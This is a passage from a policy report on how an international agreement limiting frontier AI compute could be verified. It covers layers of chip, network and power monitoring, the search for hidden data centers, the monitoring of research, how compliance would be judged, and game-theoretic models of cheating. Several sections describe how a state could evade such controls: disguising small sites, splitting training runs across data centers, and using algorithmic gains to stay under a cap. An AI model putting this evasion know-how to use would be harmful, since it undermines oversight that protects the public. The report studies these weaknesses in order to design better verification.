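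Baker compares each likely objection with something states have already accepted. On secrecy, Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that states have let inspectors work close to sensitive centrifuge designs. The warhead covers used under New START also hid technical details. If it were possible to verify what chips had done without revealing a model or its data, the remaining worry would be having foreigners in the building, which states have faced before.

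To gauge the cost of monitoring, Baker compares the IAEA's roughly 2,900 field inspections a year with an estimated 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide, only some of which held advanced AI chips. Baker also roughly estimates the economic loss from interrupting data centers at 0.006 percent of world output, compared with 0.002 percent for nuclear inspections. Baker made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the number of chips, but warns against treating any of these figures as robust. They also exclude the cost of designing and making the new hardware.

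The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA first inspected only research reactors, then all declared facilities, and only in the 1990s began to look systematically for undeclared ones. States came to accept short-notice inspections that they would once have considered an intolerable violation of sovereignty. Washington and Moscow tried out inspections on intermediate-range missiles before extending them to long-range missiles, which mattered more. An AI agreement could also begin with declarations and a few visits. But a weak first system would give states that cheat time to hide chips, as the older safeguards gave Iraq time to work on a secret nuclear weapons program.

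Nuclear arms control offers the least guidance on the problems where AI monitoring most needs it. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, and AI training has no obvious equivalent. Nuclear inspectors have never had to establish what a piece of software did on a machine, so their experience provides little evidence about whether Baker's first preparation is possible. Governments had also seen what nuclear weapons could do before they accepted inspections, whereas some of the dangers of AI remain speculative. But AI monitoring has one advantage in that a few companies dominate the production of advanced chips, while uranium and the equipment to process it are more widely spread.

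### Six layers, and the power switch

Baker and colleagues examined the missing verification technology in 2025. Drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews, they describe six sources of evidence, or "layers", for checking compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. They think any one layer, if fully built, could establish compliance with a technical rule, and several together would make up for one another's weaknesses.

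| Layer | What monitors could learn | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What code, models and data a chip handled | Some features are common; versions that could withstand a hostile state need research |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data exchanged fits the declared work | Suitable taps and methods of analysis need development |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and methods of analysis need development |
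| Whistleblower programs | Violations that employees know about | Usable with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in a developer's account | Usable with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | In use for other purposes |

The three layers that governments could use soonest depend on people, and nobody knows how well they would work. A whistleblower program and interviews can both fail if a state keeps its project to a small, loyal staff, so they are less independent of each other than either is of a power meter. The three technical layers could give much more precise evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around them until research makes substantial progress.

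Giving inspectors physical access to chips can partly make up for immature monitoring technology. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a regime based largely on a 2025 draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues. (A GPU is the type of chip most used for AI.) Owners would move their chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would have continuing access to them. Cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work would provide further evidence. If inspectors were still unsure what some chips were doing, the operator would switch those chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

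Inspectors can confirm that a rack has no power without any new cryptography. But switching it off also stops legitimate work, and permanent access gives foreign inspectors more opportunity to spy. Better chip checks would make shutdowns less frequent and the arrangement easier for governments to accept. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and do not work out how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

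### Finding the chips nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. They think enforcement would break down first with hidden chips. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. At the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and at 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-meter container.

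The 10,000-chip figure rests on a single study, Joshua Clymer's test of a program for spotting data centers in satellite images. The program detected every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state can make detection harder by disguising a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go undetected if the owner made enough effort, though the largest would be difficult to hide.

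Sites of that size matter under the invented pact's limit of 10^26 operations. An H100, like the chips in that example, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at full speed. At 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the limit in about 290 days, and 100,000 in about 29 days.

Sales records help investigators estimate how many chips could be missing. The research organization Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It had located the buildings for only about 15 percent, though it looked only for large and visible sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. On that estimate, a hidden cluster could contain at most roughly a million chips, which is still far too many to reassure a rival.

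New chips should be easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible today, though covert factories could become a problem if much simpler chips were enough to violate the agreement.

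### Monitoring research

Even with limits on chips, researchers can find ways to train better models with the chips they have, so some proposed agreements would also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 ways to detect or discourage forbidden work. It uses "verification" broadly to include preventive measures, such as keeping powerful models away from people who shouldn't have them.

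Research is harder to detect than a large training run. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two prominent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them required less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, and no known method could reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret team would eventually want more chips. The number of people worth watching is also limited. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier.

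Several of the methods need no new technology. Governments could reward and protect whistleblowers, interview researchers, use their intelligence agencies, and require several employees of a company to sign statements that it is doing no forbidden research. The American securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Signed statements cost little money, but Scher expects them to be useless against a highly competent cheat. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a legal model for short-notice inspections of suspect sites, although no member has ever requested one.

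For known companies, Scher favors automated review of code and of the requests people send to AI models, with human inspectors seeing only suspicious cases. Companies already run similar tools for their own purposes. It is harder to prove to an outsider that the tools examined everything and that nobody fooled them. Inspectors could also review large training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret team that had made a discovery on a few hidden chips would then risk exposure if it tried to use the discovery in a large run on monitored chips. These reviews would not catch a team with enough hidden chips to do the large run in secret.

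Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem and expects it to get worse as AI systems take over more of the research. A covert project today needs both chips and rare experts, who may talk to a journalist, defect or disappear from their usual jobs. Once AI systems can do the experts' work, the project will need only the chips and a copy of a capable model. Far fewer people would then be available to interview or blow the whistle, which would weaken two of the few monitoring tools already available.

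## Who would judge compliance with an AI agreement, and by what standard?

As of early December 2026, no international AI agreement with binding verification appears to exist. The United States and China have so far exchanged only promises. In September, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two governments would create a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

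The military pledge would be hard to verify even with detailed terms. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues rate states' ability to verify each other's compliance with rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of serious effort. They think states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centers, but could after five years of such effort.

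### What sensors leave open

Even with excellent sensors, governments have to decide what to look for. Daley lists some of the choices a compute threshold would require: how large an undeclared run the regime must be able to detect, with what probability, and how quickly.

Faster detection can require far more inspections. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could pass 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A system with a 95 percent chance of finding evidence of such a run within a year might satisfy a government that wants to punish violators, but it would usually find the evidence after the run had finished. A government that wants to stop the run might need a 95 percent chance of finding evidence within two weeks. If every inspection has an equal chance of success, that would require inspecting 26 times as often.

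A treaty that limits the size of training runs would also need a rule for runs split across several sites. Suppose five data centers each perform 0.3 × 10^26 operations. None exceeds the limit of 10^26, but together they reach 1.5 × 10^26. Monitors could measure each site perfectly and still not know whether to add the figures. Network records might show the sites exchanging data, but the treaty would have to specify how much exchange makes the five jobs a single run, and which government is responsible if the sites are in three countries. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to split training this way with little loss of efficiency. If they can, a limit would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

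### One estimate, two verdicts

Two governments could accept the same evidence and disagree about what to do. Suppose monitors estimate that an undeclared run used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, against a limit of 10^26. The standard error, the typical size of a mistake in such estimates, is 0.3 × 10^26, so the limit is two thirds of a standard error below the estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve and the governments know nothing else about the run, the chance that it broke the limit is about 75 percent.

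Call that chance p. If a government makes an accusation, its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the loss from accusing an innocent party. If it says nothing, its expected loss is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the loss from missing a real breach. Accusing is better when p is greater than C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

One government thinks a missed breach would be four times as bad as a false accusation. Its threshold for accusing is a 20 percent probability of a breach, so it accuses. The other worries that a false accusation would wreck the treaty, and considers it four times as bad as a missed breach. Its threshold is 80 percent, so it stays silent.

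Better measurement could lead the two governments to the same decision. With a standard error of 0.1 × 10^26, the same estimate would imply a 98 percent chance of a breach, and both would make an accusation. But they might disagree about the probability. If one government believes that runs just under the limit are three times as common as runs just over it, because most developers obey the rules, its estimate of p falls from 75 to about 50 percent. The measurements may also be biased. Anthropic said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train its models have typically been too high. If the monitors' figure were 20 percent too high, the corrected estimate would be exactly 10^26, and the chance of a breach would be 50 percent.

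A government that suspects a violation can also ask about it privately, instead of making a public accusation or staying silent. A private question does little damage if the suspicion is wrong, so a government can reasonably ask one at a much lower probability of a violation than it would need for a public accusation.

### Each party for itself, or a board

Consultative commissions gave the United States and the Soviet Union a place to raise questions about compliance. They met in secret so that delegates could discuss classified information. Ifft considers them generally effective, and counts more than 100 agreements and joint statements from START's commission alone. But each party judged the other's compliance for itself. A commission couldn't impose a verdict, and the disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile lasted for years.

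This arrangement suits states with their own satellites and analysts. Ifft asks how a country like Bolivia is supposed to make an informed decision about technical activities in Iran. In treaties with many members, smaller states often rely on an international organization instead.

At the IAEA, technical staff assess the evidence and a political board makes the formal finding of noncompliance. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the staff compare three kinds of information: what a state reports, what the agency collects through its own inspections and other work, and what it learns from other sources, including other governments. The staff draw conclusions about each state's nuclear program roughly once a year. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member governments, can then declare a state in noncompliance and report it to the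 UN Security Council.

On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. The agency had repeatedly said that Iran had not credibly explained the uranium traces at its undeclared sites. All the governments on the Board had the agency's reports, yet Russia and China voted against the finding. The vote also did not settle how anyone should respond. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

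Ifft notes that the findings of such organizations, unlike Security Council decisions, do not bind member states. The IAEA Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in 2003, and by 2005 the Council had taken no action. Ifft still thinks these organizations are well placed to judge compliance, because after the United States failed to find the weapons it had alleged in Iraq, most of the world would trust a respected international body over any single country. But governments may withhold intelligence from these organizations, so Ifft advises them to be much more careful about certifying compliance than about finding noncompliance.

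Under the 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, a technical body staffed by representatives of certain signatories would check compliance. According to Scher, each party would have to prohibit and prevent the restricted research, but the draft does not specify enforcement in detail. Scher considers the body's design mainly a political question. If the body only reported measurements, each government would judge compliance for itself, as under START. If it also issued findings, the signatories would need voting rules, and some governments would help judge their own compliance.

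Daley imagines a technical secretariat that the United States and China would run jointly. It would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access when the evidence suggested a violation. The two governments would agree in advance which breaches were significant and what their consequences would be. This would avoid the problem the Senate committee complained about with START, where military leaders never said how much cheating would matter.

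A political board would probably add little to a pact between two rivals, since two members can only agree or deadlock. It would be more useful if the pact included other countries that host AI chips, and Daley thinks a working regime would have to include them. The board would also need powers that nobody has today. Krawec considers compulsory inventories of data-center hardware sound in principle but not very feasible in the short term, because they require a central authority that can demand them.

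### When inspection looks like spying

Daley mainly argues that fear of espionage, doubt about compliance and demands for more assurance can reinforce one another. The argument starts from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare. To trust an agreement, states need to see what their rivals are doing, but the access that reassures them can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis. Missile silos are a relatively easy case because they are large, fixed and easy to distinguish from civilian buildings, but an AI data center may use the same chips to serve customers, intelligence analysts and the military. An inspector who studies its inventory, network and workload could learn how quickly the country can mobilize computing power for other purposes.

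Daley also draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Technical evidence limits the range of plausible views, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, and some of them use the uncertainty strategically. For example, a large cavern could muffle an underground nuclear explosion, but how much that mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other signs a test would leave. In the test-ban debates, opponents of a ban could emphasize the most worrying assumptions.

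Daley combines these ideas into a loop. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. The restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents cite the doubt to demand a higher standard of assurance. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI speeds up the loop because better analysis can extract more secrets from the same data, including data the other side has stored for years, so a better monitoring system can make agreement harder.

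All the steps are plausible, and the United States took the first step in START, when it accepted weaker monitoring partly to shield its own forces. But Daley offers no case in which the whole loop occurred, and over several decades states came to accept more intrusive nuclear inspections.

Whether AI monitoring can follow that path depends heavily on what Daley calls filterability, the ability to learn whether a party is complying without learning whatever else the data might reveal. One recent study measured and reduced the leakage of this other information in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley regards filterability against a hostile state as unproven. Daley also suggests that a jointly trusted panel test claims about evasion against scenarios the parties have agreed on beforehand, which would make it harder for opponents to block each draft with a new hypothetical. The Group of Scientific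 Experts is a precedent. It developed and tested monitoring methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted, but its work took two decades.

### Could a proof replace the judgment?

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. One might therefore object that compliance needs political judgment only because today's evidence is poor. If a government could use such proofs to show that none of its registered chips took part in an undeclared run above 10^26 operations, the other government would receive a yes or a no rather than an estimate to argue about, and there would be much less to spy on.

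This is partly right, because such proofs would remove the measurement error that divided the two governments in the invented example and would give the inspected side less reason to restrict access. Shavit's scheme has the same goal, but works by recomputing parts of a run. Harack and colleagues think a combination of special-purpose hardware in data centers and a jointly checked facility for private computations could work within a few years. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They treat proofs as one of three complementary approaches, alongside oversight and infrastructure, and say that finding practical arrangements will take more research and testing.

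Daley replies that a well-specified proof can limit what it reveals, under stated assumptions, but doesn't settle which remaining risk a government should accept or who should interpret ambiguous evidence. For example, a proof about registered chips doesn't cover unregistered ones. If faults kept 0.1 percent of 100,000 chips from reporting each month, inspectors would have 100 missing proofs to explain, and someone would have to decide how many were too many. Negotiators also have to choose the statement that the chips prove, since even a perfect proof that a run used 0.9 × 10^26 operations won't reassure a government that considers a run of that size dangerous.

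### How long is "in time"?

The Cold War standard of adequate verification required the United States to detect a significant violation in time to respond. For missiles, detection could take fairly long, because a rival had to build and deploy many of them before the military balance changed. But a secret training run might finish in weeks, and its owner could then copy the model. According to Daley, detecting the run only at that point would be too late to serve as a warning.

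Gan modeled how long a government would have to respond if another country secretly broke a pause on developing more capable AI. In the model, two countries pause with one six months behind the other. Before the pause, the follower gets about 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the follower secretly restarts while the leader stands still, it has fewer of the leader's ideas left to adopt as it gets closer, and needs 12 months to catch up. The leader has that long to respond. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing capacity every six months. The follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up if it restarted after a year, and 5.7 months if it restarted after two.

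Gan then calculates when cheating benefits a country. Each country receives 2.5 units of value from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 from an open race. If inspectors catch the cheating within the response window, the other side restarts and both race. With a probability q of timely detection, cheating is worth 3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q on average, which falls below the 2.5 from mutual restraint once q exceeds about 32 percent.

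A shorter window requires more monitoring to keep q at 32 percent. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 units it gains by avoiding a race. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, 1.5 units is enough if the window is at least 6.9 months. After 18.9 months of the pause, the window is shorter than that, and the agreement costs each side more than it is worth.

The date is sensitive to the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. If the leader needs a month to restart its program, the date moves earlier, to month 14.8. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, and the two countries could not sustain the agreement at all at the original monitoring cost. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and warns that the result is not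 an estimate of how long a treaty would last.

Two of Gan's assumptions affect how well the result applies to a real pact. Gan assumes the leader loses its strategic position once the follower overtakes it, but in the same model a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan also counts the resources that monitoring consumes but not the secrets it might expose, which are central to Coe and Vaynman's argument. If those secrets were worth as much to each country as the resources, the cost of monitoring would double and there would be no agreement.

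In the model, the amount of monitoring needed also depends heavily on the standard chosen. At a 32 percent chance of detection, a country would not gain from cheating on average, but 68 percent of attempts would still succeed. If the "high confidence" that adequate verification called for means a 90 percent chance of timely detection, reaching it at the start of Gan's pause would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would be willing to pay for.

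### Keeping to the limit while defeating its purpose

Timely detection helps only if the limit still covers the dangerous activity. A limit of 10^26 would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier. Anthropic said in its December statement that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, though it still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

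Finke (2026) concludes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development, even if set below the amounts developers commonly use, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities by using more compute when they answer questions, without a new training run.

If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years. A party to the invented pact could then train an equally capable model with a quarter of the permitted compute. Its declarations would be accurate and inspectors would have no violation to report, but its rival would still face the kind of model the negotiators wanted to control.

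Someone would need the authority to change the limit. Lowering it would cover smaller data centers, which are harder to find, and expose more ordinary business to inspection. The alternative is to also restrict research, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would.

Finke considers the opposite decision, when to relax a limit, and finds little guidance in earlier arms control and environmental treaties, none of which specified conditions for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends that the agreement run for a fixed initial period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for safe development, and that states be allowed to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. An expert council could advise on whether AI had become safe enough, but governments might weigh the risks differently and see a binding verdict as a loss of sovereignty. They would probably object at least as strongly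 to a council that could tighten the limit, because it might force their companies to stop previously legal work.
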